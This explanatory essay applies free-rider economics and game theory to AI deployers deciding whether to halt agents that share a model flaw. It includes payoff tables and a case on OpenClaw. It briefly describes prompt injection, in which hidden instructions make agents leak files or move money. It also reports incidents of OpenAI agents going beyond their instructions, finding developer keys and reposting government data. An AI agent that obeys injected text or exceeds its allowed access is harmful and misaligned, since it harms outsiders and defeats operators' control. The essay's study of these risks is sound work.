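# Free-riding on precaution when deployers decide independently whether to halt AI systems

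## What it means to halt an AI system, and why one deployer's halt protects others

An organisation that switches off an AI system because it may be dangerous bears the losses alone, but the added safety benefits everyone, including its rivals. This tempts each organisation to free-ride, which is what economists call benefiting from protection that others provide without contributing to it. The same problem occurs with pollution and national defence. It arises with AI because many organisations now run systems on the same few models, and each usually decides for itself whether to keep its system on.

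Suppose ten firms each run an AI agent, software that carries out tasks on its own with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a payment account. All ten agents use the same underlying model. A researcher publishes a flaw in the model that lets a hidden instruction on an ordinary web page make an agent send out files or move money. There is no fix yet. Each firm earns $2m a month from its agent, and nobody has been harmed so far. Each must decide whether to switch its agent off without knowing what the other nine will do.

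A shared flaw is a defect present in many systems at once, usually because they use the same model or component. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found that nearly all relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. A flaw in one family could therefore reach a large part of the market, although the agents do not necessarily share any particular flaw, since firms run different versions and add their own filters.

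Something close to the ten-firm case happened in early 2026 with OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. The OECD's AI incident monitor entry, *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), lists several weaknesses, including a way to bypass the login check. Fortune (2026) also reported leaked data, unintended commands and hijacking through "prompt injection", where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Companies responded one at a time. A WIRED report, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, describes a startup executive warning 20 employees to keep the tool off company hardware, and a Meta executive telling his team to keep it off their work laptops or risk losing their jobs.

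### Deployers, developers and ways of stopping

A deployer is an organisation that runs an AI system in its own service or business, whether or not it built the system. The developer is the organisation that built it. Article 3 of the EU AI Act makes nearly the same distinction, but it calls the developer a "provider" and also uses that term for companies that have a system built for them and sell it under their own name. One company can be both developer and deployer. OpenAI, for example, trains the GPT models and runs ChatGPT on them. The Act allows for this, since its definition of putting a system into service includes supply "for own use".

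A halt is a deployer's decision to stop running a system, for a time or for good, because it may cause harm. Its plainest form is taking the product offline, so that the agent stops working for every user. A narrower step is to withdraw one model version and carry on with another. In June 2026 Anthropic, which develops Claude, disabled two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers while its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) makes clear that this was compliance with a government order and not a voluntary choice, but the step itself is the same. (The EU Act uses "withdrawal" differently, for measures that keep a system from reaching the market. Its word for taking a system out of service where deployers already have it is "recall". A withdrawal in the Act's sense would leave all ten agents running.)

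A deployer can also restrict a single function. In the ten-firm case, an agent that can't open web pages can't read the hidden instruction, so disabling browsing might remove most of the danger while preserving some of the revenue. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) describe a range of such steps, from blocking particular users and limiting how often anyone can call the model to shutting it down fully or destroying it. They propose the milder steps partly to make companies more willing to act as a precaution. Where a partial restriction works, the dilemma is less severe because the firm gives up less for the same safety.

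A training pause differs from a halt because it stops the building or testing of a model but leaves products already in use running. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI announced such a pause in September 2026, after reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Training pauses raise separate questions about restraint among rivals, but one would not help the ten firms, because their flawed model is already deployed.

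How much of a problem separate decisions pose depends on who controls access to the model. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off all ten firms with one decision. O'Brien and colleagues limit their proposals to models of that kind, because nobody can enforce such restrictions on a model that users have downloaded. The problem is therefore worst when each firm holds its own copy, or when the developer could act but leaves the choice to its customers.

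### What a halt costs

The first cost of halting is lost revenue, which in the example is $2m a month until the repair is finished. Some of that revenue may never return, because customers who need a working service will look for one elsewhere. If they move to a rival with the same flaw, the halt also removes less of the danger.

Customers also build their own work on top of the system. A shop may use the agent to process refunds, or a clinic may use it to send appointment letters, and a sudden shutdown interrupts that work. O'Brien and colleagues warn that in certain industries the interruption could kill people or do serious economic harm, so a halt can injure outsiders as well as protect them. They also expect this harm to grow as users come to depend on a model. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, when hardly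 anyone had built anything on either. An agent that has handled a company's invoices for two years is much harder to withdraw.

After a halt, the firm has to find the cause of the problem, fix it and test the fix, perhaps with outside testers so that customers trust the result. It also has to tell customers what happened and restore the service. It may owe refunds or service credits, and it may face legal claims if its contracts didn't reserve the right to suspend the service.

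The last cost, to the firm's reputation, is hard to estimate. A firm that switches off its system in effect announces that the system was dangerous, while nine competitors with the same flaw announce nothing. Customers may see the halt as an admission of carelessness, or equally as a sign of good character, and a firm known for caution could benefit. O'Brien and colleagues base their argument on outages and product recalls in other industries, and they do not estimate any of these costs for AI.

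### How the protection reaches other people

Each running agent adds to the risk of an accident, and many of the people an accident would hurt never chose to use the agent. Condon described incidents in which OpenAI's agents found developer keys for a Department of Education website, and took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. No confidential data appears to have leaked, but if it had, the agencies and the people in their files would have borne much of the harm. A deployer that halts its agents removes its own contribution to that risk.

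Harm can also spread between systems. Suppose an attacker hijacks the agent at one of the ten firms and has it email a hidden instruction to suppliers and clients. Some of these recipients run agents that read incoming mail, and those agents may obey the instruction and pass it on. Switching off one agent stops it from passing the instruction on. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter (Grey and Segerie, 2025), lists cascading failures across connected infrastructure among the risks that no single party intends and for which responsibility is diffuse. The EU Act's definition of systemic risk likewise requires harm that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain". Neither source includes an estimate of how often this happens, and the benefit of one firm's halt depends on how tightly the systems are connected.

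One deployer's halt can also protect others by preserving trust in the industry. Outsiders often cannot tell a careful deployer from a careless one, so they judge all deployers by the worst incidents. After reports in October 2026 of an incident at Anthropic similar to earlier ones at OpenAI, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus concluded that the current generation of agents as a whole could not be trusted. In *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market*, Marcus (2026) wanted them taken off sale like cars with defective brakes, whoever made them. Marcus was already a critic of the industry, so his essay is weak evidence of how ordinary customers react. But if customers and legislators reason in the same way, the other nine firms lose business after one firm's accident, including any that had halted their systems.

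The protection a halt gives depends on which other systems keep running. In June, Anthropic objected that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities that had apparently prompted the order against Fable 5, without anyone bypassing their safeguards. If so, removing one model made those vulnerabilities only slightly harder to find.

### Why the protection invites free-riding

An externality is a harm or benefit that a decision brings to people other than the one who makes it. The accident risk that a running agent puts on the public and on rival firms is an externality, and halting the agent removes that risk. The resulting safety is a public good, because nobody can keep people who didn't contribute from enjoying it, and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian treats the reliability of computer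 systems as a public good, because it often depends on the work of many people who each bear the burden of their own effort.

People tend to contribute too little to public goods of this sort. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions: what each member of a group gets depends mainly on what the others do, each member loses more by contributing than they gain from it, and one member's choice has little effect on the rest. A contribution can be restraint rather than money, as when a factory limits its pollution or a deployer halts an AI system. The philosopher Tim Juvshik, in *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem*, applied the idea to AI in 2023, when an open letter asked laboratories to pause training for six months. He argued that companies that carried on would free-ride on those that stopped.

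Two firms are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose A and B each earn $2m a month from an agent with the shared flaw. Each running agent adds a 3% monthly chance of an accident that costs *both* firms $50m in lost customers, whichever of them caused it. Three per cent of $50m is $1.5m, so every running agent costs each firm $1.5m a month on average. Leaving aside the expense of stopping and restarting, the monthly results in millions of dollars are:

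| | B halts | B keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| **A halts** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −1.5, B: +0.5 |
| **A keeps running** | A: +0.5, B: −1.5 | A: −1.0, B: −1.0 |

If B halts, A makes $0.5m a month by running and nothing by halting. If B runs, A loses $1m by running and $1.5m by halting. A is $0.5m better off running whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both run and each loses $1m a month, although both would have broken even if both had halted.

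When both firms keep their agents running, they are in an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its own choice alone. It is the only equilibrium here, and it leaves both firms worse off than a joint halt would. This is because a running agent earns its owner $2m, which is more than the $1.5m it costs the owner but less than the $3m it costs the two firms together. The gap between the owner's cost and the total cost widens with more firms in the same position, so ten deployers have a harder time avoiding this outcome than two.

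Strictly speaking, free-riding occurs only in the two cells where one firm halts and the other benefits. When both keep running, neither is free-riding, because there is no protection to benefit from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy still counts this as a free-rider problem, in its "non-production" form. The problem may therefore be at its worst in an industry where no firm has halted.

The table leaves out harm to the public. If the chance of an accident falls from 3% to 1% per agent, each running agent costs each firm only $0.5m a month, so each firm earns $1m with both agents on. Neither firm then wants a joint halt, and there is no free-rider problem between them. But if an accident would also cost outsiders $1,000m, the two agents together impose an expected loss of $20m a month on people who have no say in the matter. A promise between the firms to halt together would solve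 the 3% case, but they would have no reason to make one in the 1% case.

### Halts that raise no collective problem

When a flaw hurts mainly the firm that runs the system, self-interest gives the firm enough reason to halt it. In 2012 a software fault at the trading firm Knight Capital cost it $440m in under an hour. Knight had reason to stop the system whatever its competitors did, but it struggled to do so fast enough.

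Much of the reaction to OpenClaw was also self-protection. The startup executive warned that the tool was high-risk "for our environment", meaning the company's own machines and accounts. A company that keeps a leaky agent away from its files gets most of the benefit itself, so it has good reason to act whatever others do. These bans are therefore poor evidence that companies would give up revenue to protect strangers. The Tay and Galactica shutdowns are similarly weak evidence, because much of the embarrassment fell on Microsoft and Meta, and the companies had little business to lose.

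A halt can also protect others a great deal without needing any outside pressure. If the accident chance in the two-firm example rises to 5%, each running agent costs its own operator an expected $2.5m a month against $2m of revenue. Each firm then halts its own agent regardless of what the other does, and protects the other firm as a by-product.

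## The argument that independent deployers halt too little

The claim that deployers will halt too little when each decides for itself rests on five premises:

1. Halting costs the deployer money.
2. Most of the safety from a halt goes to other people.
3. A deployer that keeps running keeps its profit.
4. Each deployer decides alone, without a binding promise from the others.
5. Nobody pays a deployer for halting.

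If all five are true, a deployer weighs the whole cost of a halt against a fraction of its benefit, and will decide against some halts that are worth far more than they cost. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compiles a similar list from older work in game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on one another. One of its conditions is that every party would be better off if all showed restraint. The argument about halting doesn't need that condition, because it also applies when only outsiders would gain from a joint halt, as in the two-firm example with a 1% accident chance.

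### The halting rule

Suppose n deployers run systems with a shared flaw, and each earns a monthly profit b from its system. Each running system adds a chance p of an accident that month. An accident costs every deployer L, including any that have halted, and costs outsiders H in total.

A deployer that halts gives up b. It also lowers the chance of an accident by p, and since an accident would cost it L, it saves pL on average. If it looks only at its own accounts, it halts when

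b < pL.

The same halt saves L for each of the other n − 1 deployers and H for outsiders, again with probability p. The total saving is p(nL + H), so if a dollar of loss counts equally whoever bears it, the deployer should halt when

b < p(nL + H).

When b lies between pL and p(nL + H), the deployer keeps running although a halt would be better overall. The rule treats accidents in different systems as separate events whose losses add up. (Where one running system is enough for the whole disaster, a single halt achieves much less.)

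Other models have the same gap. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), a firm decides how far to deploy AI that also exposes it to security breaches. If a breach costs outsiders e times what it costs the firm, the expected damage is (1 + e)pL, but the firm counts only pL. It therefore deploys at least as much as would be best for society, and possibly more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) reaches a similar result for two players racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the mental work humans can. A catastrophe costs each player D, or 2D in total, so even a player that fully accounts for its own loss deploys too early.

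### The ten-deployer example

Suppose the ten firms with the flawed agent each earn $2m a month. Each running agent adds a 1% monthly chance of an accident, which would cost each of the ten firms $50m and outsiders $1,000m. These figures make the arithmetic easy and do not come from any real system.

A firm that halts avoids $0.5m a month in expected losses (1% of $50m) but gives up $2m in earnings, so it is $1.5m better off running whatever the other firms do. If the other nine run, it loses $3m a month by running and $4.5m by halting. If they halt, it makes $1.5m by running and nothing by halting. All ten therefore run, and each earns $2m a month but bears $5m in expected losses, which leaves it $3m worse off than if all ten had halted.

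One halt saves a total of 1% of $1,500m, or $15m a month. The firm that pays for the halt gets $0.5m of this, a thirtieth, while the other nine firms get $4.5m and outsiders get $10m. In principle, the other nine could cover the firm's $1.5m shortfall and still be $3m ahead. But each would rather the other eight paid, so this payment is also subject to free-riding.

The gap between private and social thresholds is easier to see if the accident chance varies and the other figures stay the same:

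| Monthly accident chance per system | Each firm deciding alone | The ten firms deciding jointly | Best choice once outsiders count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.13% | Run | Run | Run |
| 0.13% to 0.4% | Run | Run | Halt |
| 0.4% to 4% | Run | Halt | Halt |
| Above 4% | Halt | Halt | Halt |

Firms deciding alone make the wrong choice from 0.13% to 4%, a thirtyfold range. Between 0.4% and 4%, which includes the example's 1%, they would welcome an agreement that stopped them all, but below 0.4% they would not.

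The rule leaves out the agents' value to their users, who lose the service during a halt. This value could be large. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, studied card payments for consumer AI services and expect competition to leave consumers with a large share of the value these services create. Counting this value makes a halt harder to justify. In the example, though, running an agent would be the better choice only if its users gained more than $13m a month from it, over six times its profit.

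### Replacement by rivals that keep running

The argument so far has assumed that a halt removes all of the halted system's risk. In practice, some users will move to rival systems, and part of the risk will move with them. Suppose 80% of a halted agent's use moves to equally risky rivals, and risk rises in proportion to use. The halt removes one percentage point of accident risk, but the rivals add back 0.8 points. The deployer that halts now saves only 0.2% of $50m, or $0.1m a month, and still gives up the full $2m.

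The saving to everyone falls as well, from $15m to $3m. If the rivals' agents were more than 25% riskier per user than the halted one, the halt would make an accident more likely. A careful deployer could then have a good reason, unrelated to free-riding, to keep its agent running. Halting does more good if some rivals don't have the flaw, because users who move to them are safer and still have a working service. If all ten firms halt at once, users have no flawed agent to move to.

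Replacement also makes a large accident less of a deterrent. With no replacement, each firm would choose to halt if an accident would cost it more than $200m. With 80% replacement, that threshold rises to $1,000m. With full replacement, no loss is large enough, because the firm faces the same risk whether it halts or not. Tan found an extreme form of this in the AGI race and named it the "cancellation effect". The catastrophe harms both players whoever causes it, so making it larger gives neither player more reason to let the rival go first, and the race does not slow. This result assumes that the winner takes almost the entire prize, which is a much stronger assumption than any needed for an ordinary agent business.

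The temptation to continue also grows as other firms halt, because with replacement their customers move to the firms still running. Without replacement, it stays at $1.5m a month however many firms have halted. The table below assumes that 80% of each halted firm's original users move, that they spread evenly over the agents still running, and that profit and risk both rise in proportion to use.

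| Agents still running | Monthly profit of each | What a halt would save its owner | Gain from continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $2.0m | $0.1m | $1.9m |
| 5 | $3.6m | $0.1m | $3.5m |
| 2 | $8.4m | $0.1m | $8.3m |
| 1 | $16.4m | $4.1m | $12.3m |

The last firm would save more by halting than the others did, because its users would have no other firm to switch to. But by then it earns eight times its original profit, so it also has the most to lose by halting. Its halt would be worth $123m a month to everyone combined.

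In reality the last firm might not have enough computing power to serve that many people, at least at first. The University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (2026) noted in April that Anthropic had tightened its usage caps because demand was outgrowing its infrastructure.

### How many users would move

Nobody has measured replacement after a halt, and the 80% is only an illustration. Researchers have better evidence on how readily customers change provider in normal times. Egan and colleagues used card records covering 174 million US consumers and found that the major AI providers kept only 20% to 45% of their paying customers over a year, less than many other subscription businesses. Switching rose when a company released a major new model. The researchers also estimated that consumers have much weaker preferences for a particular provider than for AI in general, and increasingly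 treat the services as substitutes. This suggests that a halted consumer assistant would lose many of its users to rivals. However, a customer who cancels may stop paying for AI rather than switch, and the data exclude free users and business contracts.

Many people wouldn't even need to open a new account. The 170 active users surveyed for *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) used an average of 2.83 AI platforms, and only 17.6% used just one. The sample was small and unusually tech-savvy, so the general public probably uses fewer.

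The evidence is mixed on how easily companies that build software on top of a model can switch to another. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found that apps on OpenRouter, a marketplace for language models, commonly use several models at once. Such apps could redirect their traffic quickly. But new models varied widely in whether they took use from competitors or brought in new users, which suggests that some models have no close substitute. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) from the same marketplace, argues that switching becomes difficult once users have built their workflows around a model.

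High switching costs would keep more of the risk from moving to rivals during a short halt. They could also make the halt more expensive for the firm, because a customer that has rebuilt its invoicing on a rival's model has little reason to switch back. Replacement is therefore likely to be fast for consumer chat and slower for agents built into a business's operations, where customers who leave may never return.

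### Whether caution pays for itself

Customers might reward a deployer for halting. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) sets out a respectable economic argument for this. If buyers prefer safe products and can tell which ones are safe, they will pay less for dangerous products or avoid them, and a company that sells a dangerous product will lose its reputation. In the ten-deployer example, the reward would have to be worth more than $1.5m for each month of the halt, or three quarters of the agent's profit.

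A reward of that size seems unlikely on present evidence. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants. People who used both Claude and a competing assistant ranked Claude as more trustworthy in every pairing, but Claude also had by far the largest gap between users' and non-users' ratings. Zou concludes that trust comes more from using an assistant than from its reputation. If so, a halt might impress a firm's existing customers but do little to attract new ones, who can't try a product that is switched off. Users in the survey were willing to pay for some protection, and would pay the most, $11.20 a month, to keep human staff from reading their conversations. But that protects the person paying, while most of the benefit of a halt goes to other people.

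The second premise, that most of the safety goes to others, fails when a deployer bears most of the harm itself. The example assumes that an accident costs each of the ten firms $50m, whichever of them caused it. If the firm at fault also lost $150m in cancelled contracts and damages, its expected loss from running the system would be 1% of $200m, which equals its $2m profit. Any further loss would make it halt without outside pressure. Courts can add to this loss by making the firm pay for harm to outsiders, so liability is one possible remedy.

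How much of the harm falls on the deployer depends on the kind of accident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) warns that one careless AI developer could devastate the whole industry, much as the Three Mile Island accident damaged nuclear power. That would be a large L shared by everyone, and the article predicts that firms will therefore take much less care than they should. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) focuses more on diffuse or delayed harm that is hard to trace to its source. For example, when a company's system produces sexual images of people without their consent, the victims bear much of the harm. In such cases the deployer at fault may lose hardly more than anyone else, which makes the second premise more plausible.

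Deployers may also care about more than profit. Askell and colleagues treat the purely profit-driven company as a worst case and do not believe that real companies are like that, since the people who run and staff them care about the effects of their products. The halting rule can include this concern. A firm that gave outsiders' losses 15% of the weight of its own would add 1% of $150m to its $0.5m, for a total of $2m, and would be indifferent between halting and running. A fairly small amount of concern for other people could therefore close the gap in this example, though with 80% replacement it would have to be much larger.

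### One owner of several systems

The argument also assumes that each system has a different owner. If one company owned five of the ten agents, it would bear five deployers' losses in any accident, or $250m. Running each agent would cost it an expected $2.5m a month (1% of $250m), more than the $2m profit from that agent, so it would halt all five without any agreement or order. With four agents it would break even, so in this example five is the smallest number that gives an owner a financial reason to halt.

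The other five firms would keep running their systems, because each still saves only $0.5m by halting. Their expected losses would fall by half, and each would lose $0.5m a month instead of $3m. They would be free-riding in the strict sense. Halting is still worth it for the large company, whose monthly loss falls from $15m to $12.5m.

Customers can undo this by switching to other firms' agents. If 80% of the use of the large company's five agents moved to the other five firms, halting them all would cost the company $10m of profit and save it only $2.5m in expected losses. A full halt loses the company money if more than a fifth of the use moves. Concentrated ownership therefore helps most where customers have few alternatives, but a halt also harms customers most in those markets.

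A company that owned all ten agents would solve the free-riding problem among the firms, but it would still ignore the risk to outsiders. It would halt only if each agent earned less than $5m a month, when the better threshold is $15m, so the public would still be exposed to a good deal of risk.

The consumer market is concentrated. In Zou's survey, ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% of users and Gemini for 25%, so OpenAI would bear a large part of any general loss of trust in assistants. But many smaller companies build their own products on a few models, and the ten-firm picture describes their situation better.

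### Why most industries keep their products safe

Askell and colleagues themselves raised an objection to this argument. Careful companies face careless competitors in most markets, so if the argument were right without qualification, one would expect dangerous products everywhere. Yet drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not generally compete by cutting safety to the minimum. Askell and colleagues answered that in older industries, regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers' reactions make companies pay for more of the harm they cause, and together these keep competition from pushing safety below a certain level.

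In the halting rule, a fine reduces the profit from running a dangerous system, a damages award moves part of H onto the company that caused it, and losing customers after an accident raises L. Drug companies are as tempted to free-ride as companies in any other industry, but these pressures outweigh the temptation often enough that most companies behave acceptably.

Askell and colleagues thought all of these pressures were weaker for AI. Customers can't judge the safety of a complex model, and companies and regulators may not be able to measure it either. Much of the harm falls on third parties, and when it is spread thinly, as with a general loss of trust in online sources, courts can't easily blame one company. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and companies can move to another country. Some of this is out of date, since there was little law aimed specifically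 at AI in 2019 and the EU now has its AI Act, but a model's safety is still difficult to judge.

Their argument was about companies racing to release a system first, and they accepted that being first may not be worth much in AI. The case for expecting too few halts doesn't require an advantage to being first, only that a deployer is earning money from a product already on the market.

They also listed five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate: more trust that the others will cooperate, larger gains if everyone cooperates, smaller losses for a company that cooperates alone, smaller gains for one that takes advantage of the others, and larger losses if nobody cooperates. In the ten-deployer example, trust alone doesn't help, because a firm that is certain the other nine will halt still makes $1.5m by running. Either the payoffs have to change, or the firms have to deal with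 one another repeatedly, so that a firm that exploits the others this month is worse off later.

### Over-deployment when nobody checks the work

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the argument from developing AI to using it. They observe that AI agents are becoming cheap to run, while human time to check their work remains scarce. They measure hidden harm by multiplying the number of agents, the share of their work that nobody can verify, and the share that departs from what people wanted. With 1,000 agents, 60% of the work unverified and 5% of it misdirected, the equivalent of 30 agents would be doing harm or wasting resources unnoticed.

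In Catalini and colleagues' model, a firm chooses how many agents to run and how much to spend on checking them. It subtracts from its profit the hidden harm multiplied by a price, which they call the "priced liability wedge". The price stands for everything that makes the harm costly to the firm, including insurance requirements, lawsuits and reputational damage. When the price is high, the firm spends more on checking. When it is close to zero, the firm spends as little as it can and runs unchecked agents on a large scale, because it keeps the gains while the rest of the economy bears most of the risk. They call this the central market failure of an economy that runs on agents.

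The conclusion depends heavily on how small a share of the expected harm deployers actually bear, which the model can't establish. In the ten-deployer example, a firm bears one thirtieth of the expected harm from its agent, which would count as a small share. Knight Capital's share was very large, because it bore the cost of its own software fault.

The ten deployers have read about the flaw and keep running anyway, whereas in the model of Catalini and colleagues, a firm that saves money on checking may never find out that its agents are doing damage. A deployer that pays little for the damage has less reason to halt a system it knows to be dangerous, and also less reason to look for the danger, so some deployers will never consider whether to halt.

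## How separate halts combine into protection

In the ten-deployer example, each halt removes one percentage point of accident risk, however many other firms have already halted. With some hazards, though, nine halts out of ten achieve nothing, and with others a single halt is enough. How halts combine affects how many firms will halt, and whether a firm that expects the others to halt has more or less reason to do so itself.

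Varian separates three cases, following earlier work by the economist Jack Hirshleifer. Safety depends on the sum of everyone's effort in the "total effort" case, on whoever does least in the "weakest link" case, and on whoever does most in the "best shot" case. He illustrates these with a walled city. The strength of a single wall may depend on the combined work of its builders or on the height of its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest may matter.

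### Total effort: every halt lowers the risk

Suppose ten agents handle payments, and each could independently send a large sum to the wrong place. Switching off any one of them prevents some of the mistakes, so this is a total-effort hazard, like the ten-deployer example.

In Varian's version, parties can choose any amount of effort, and each extra unit reduces the risk by less than the one before. Each party adds effort until the burden of another unit would outweigh its benefit to that party alone. Identical parties reach this point at the same total effort however many there are. But the best total for the group rises with the number of parties, because each unit benefits more of them, so the gap between actual and best effort grows.

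For example, suppose the chance of failure is e^−X, where X is the parties' total effort, and a unit of effort costs a party a tenth of what it would lose in a failure. Parties acting separately stop adding effort once the chance of failure falls to 10%, however many of them there are. The best level for the group as a whole is 5% with two parties and 1% with ten.

In this model, when costs or stakes differ, the party for which protection is worth most relative to its cost takes all the precautions. The company that owned five of the ten agents was in a similar position. The party that takes the precautions may not be the one that could do so at the lowest cost, so the group can get too little protection at too high a cost.

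Having the parties act in turn doesn't improve protection and can reduce it. A party that moves first can do nothing and leave the job to the next one. A firm that credibly announces early that it will keep its agent on may therefore leave the halting to a more worried rival. Varian concludes that the party with the least to gain relative to its cost should go first, so that the party with the most to gain can't pass the job on. In the ten-deployer example the order makes no difference, since even the first halt isn't worth its cost to any single firm.

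### Weakest link: one running system is enough

Suppose the risk is that a model will guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The novice needs only one running copy, so halting nine of ten deployments would barely hinder them. Anthropic used the same reasoning when it objected to the order against Fable 5.

The ten-deployer figures can be adapted to this case. Let the monthly chance of an accident be 10% as long as any of the ten systems is running, and zero once all are off. An accident still costs each firm $50m, so the expected loss is $5m, and each firm still earns $2m by running. One firm's monthly result, in millions of dollars, then depends on the others as follows:

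| | All nine others halt | At least one other keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| **The firm halts** | 0 | −5 |
| **The firm keeps running** | −3 | −3 |

If all ten firms run, each loses $3m a month, as in the original example. But now a firm that expects the other nine to halt does best by halting too, because if it keeps running, it destroys the protection it would be free-riding on. "All halt" and "all run" are both equilibria.

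Varian lets the amount of effort vary and so finds a range of equilibria, in each of which everyone matches the lowest effort. With identical parties, the best of these is also the best outcome for the group, whatever its size, because each added party adds costs and benefits in the same proportion. This result is much more hopeful than the one under total effort, but it counts only the parties' own costs and benefits. If an accident cost each firm $10m instead of $50m, each would expect to lose $1m, and all ten would keep running even though outsiders still stood to lose an expected $100m a month.

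With the payoffs in the table, halting makes sense for a firm only if it sees at least a 40% chance that all nine others will halt. If it judges each of them separately, it has to be about 90% sure of each one. With a hundred firms and the same payoffs, it would have to be 99% sure. Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), in *Security investment (failures) in five economic environments*, reach the same conclusion for computer networks, where the slightest rumour of one defector in a large group can make protection collapse. In their model the parties can fall back on protecting only themselves, for example by keeping good backups. A deployer could likewise isolate its own records and leave its agent running, but this would not protect outsiders.

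If the firms decide in turn, the last firm will halt once it sees that the other nine have. The ninth firm can foresee this and will halt too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier firm, back to the first. Varian shows that the best equilibrium is then the only one. This requires that halts be visible and that each firm trust the later ones to recognize their own interest. A legal standard of care could also give the firms a level of precaution to converge on.

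In a weakest-link system, the party most reluctant to halt sets the level of protection for everyone. A larger group is more likely to include someone very reluctant, so these systems become less reliable as they grow.

If all of a halted firm's users move to equally risky rivals, the danger doesn't fall until the last system is shut down, so replacement can turn a total-effort hazard into a weakest-link one. Replacement also increases what the last firm still running its system can earn. In the table, that firm earns only its usual $2m, less than the $5m it expects to lose. If it picked up more than a sixth of the other nine firms' business, it would earn more than $5m, and "all halt" would no longer be an equilibrium. The hopeful result therefore applies mainly where users have nowhere else to go, or where the last firm couldn't serve them.

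The industry-wide disaster described in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* is a weakest-link problem only if a single careless firm is nearly certain to cause it. If each careless firm instead adds a small chance of disaster, every firm that becomes careful lowers the risk even if others stay careless, and the incentives are closer to those of total effort.

### Best shot: one public warning protects everyone

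Suppose nobody has published the flaw, as a researcher did in the original story, but engineers at all ten firms have privately noticed their agents obeying instructions from web pages. If one firm takes its agent offline and explains why, the developer can repair the model for everyone, and a second warning would add nothing. But the firm that gives the first warning has to go without its agent, so each firm would prefer that another did it.

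This is the "volunteer's dilemma", which the sociologist Andreas Diekmann introduced in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Everyone receives a benefit v if at least one person acts, and each person who acts loses a smaller amount c. If nobody acts, nobody gets anything. Diekmann points out that no choice is best regardless of what the others do, because acting is worthwhile only if nobody else does.

There are equilibria in which exactly one party acts, but identical parties that can't communicate have no way to pick that party. The equilibrium that treats them all alike has each one acting with some probability. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, sets out the derivation. A party that acts gets v − c for certain. A party that waits gets v unless all n − 1 others also wait. It will leave the choice to chance only if the two are worth the same, which requires the probability that all the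 others wait to be c/v. Each party therefore waits with probability (c/v)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody acts is

(c/v)^(n/(n−1)).

Suppose the warning would save each firm an expected $5m and cost the firm that gives it $1m, so c/v is 0.2.

| Number of firms | Chance that a given firm acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

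Adding firms makes a warning less likely, because each firm's greater reliance on the others outweighs the larger number of potential volunteers. The firms also gain nothing on average from the chance to free-ride, since, as Diekmann notes, the expected payoff is no higher than what a party could secure by simply acting. If the warning cost its sender more than $5m, no firm would give it, although it would be worth up to $150m to the ten firms and outsiders together.

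In laboratory experiments, groups have produced volunteers more often than the theory predicts. Kopányi-Peuker had 648 people play the game once, for a benefit of €10 and a cost of either €5 or €8. Groups of three produced a volunteer 67% of the time at the lower cost and 41% at the higher. All sixteen larger groups, which had between 15 and about 100 members, produced at least one. For groups of 15, the theory predicts a volunteer only 52% of the time at the lower cost and 21% at the higher. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) also found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, but that a smaller share of those groups had no volunteer.

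Goeree and colleagues can account for this by adding some randomness to people's choices, since a few unplanned volunteers are enough in a large group. A company is less likely to shut down a profitable product on impulse, so the finding may not carry over to deployers. Halts may also come late. Kopányi-Peuker describes an experiment by Babcock and colleagues in which groups of three had two minutes to find a volunteer. About 84% of the groups succeeded, but roughly two thirds of those did so only in the last moments. If ten flawed agents were running while deployers waited, each month of waiting would carry about a 10% chance of an accident.

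The obvious remedy is for the firms to communicate, so they can agree on which one will act and perhaps compensate that firm. Grossklags and colleagues expect such side payments to work in small groups but become harder to arrange in large ones.

An AI system's developer can protect every customer with one repair, which makes it seem the natural volunteer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that sells access to competing firms. The developer's safety training helps all of them, while a firm's own training helps only itself. The developer may invest too little because its fees capture only part of what the training is worth, but the firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's profit. The model covers everyday errors such as bad advice, whose costs fall on the firm that makes them, not catastrophes. It still shows that underinvestment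 isn't universal, because firms may spend freely on precautions whose benefits they keep.

### Interdependent security

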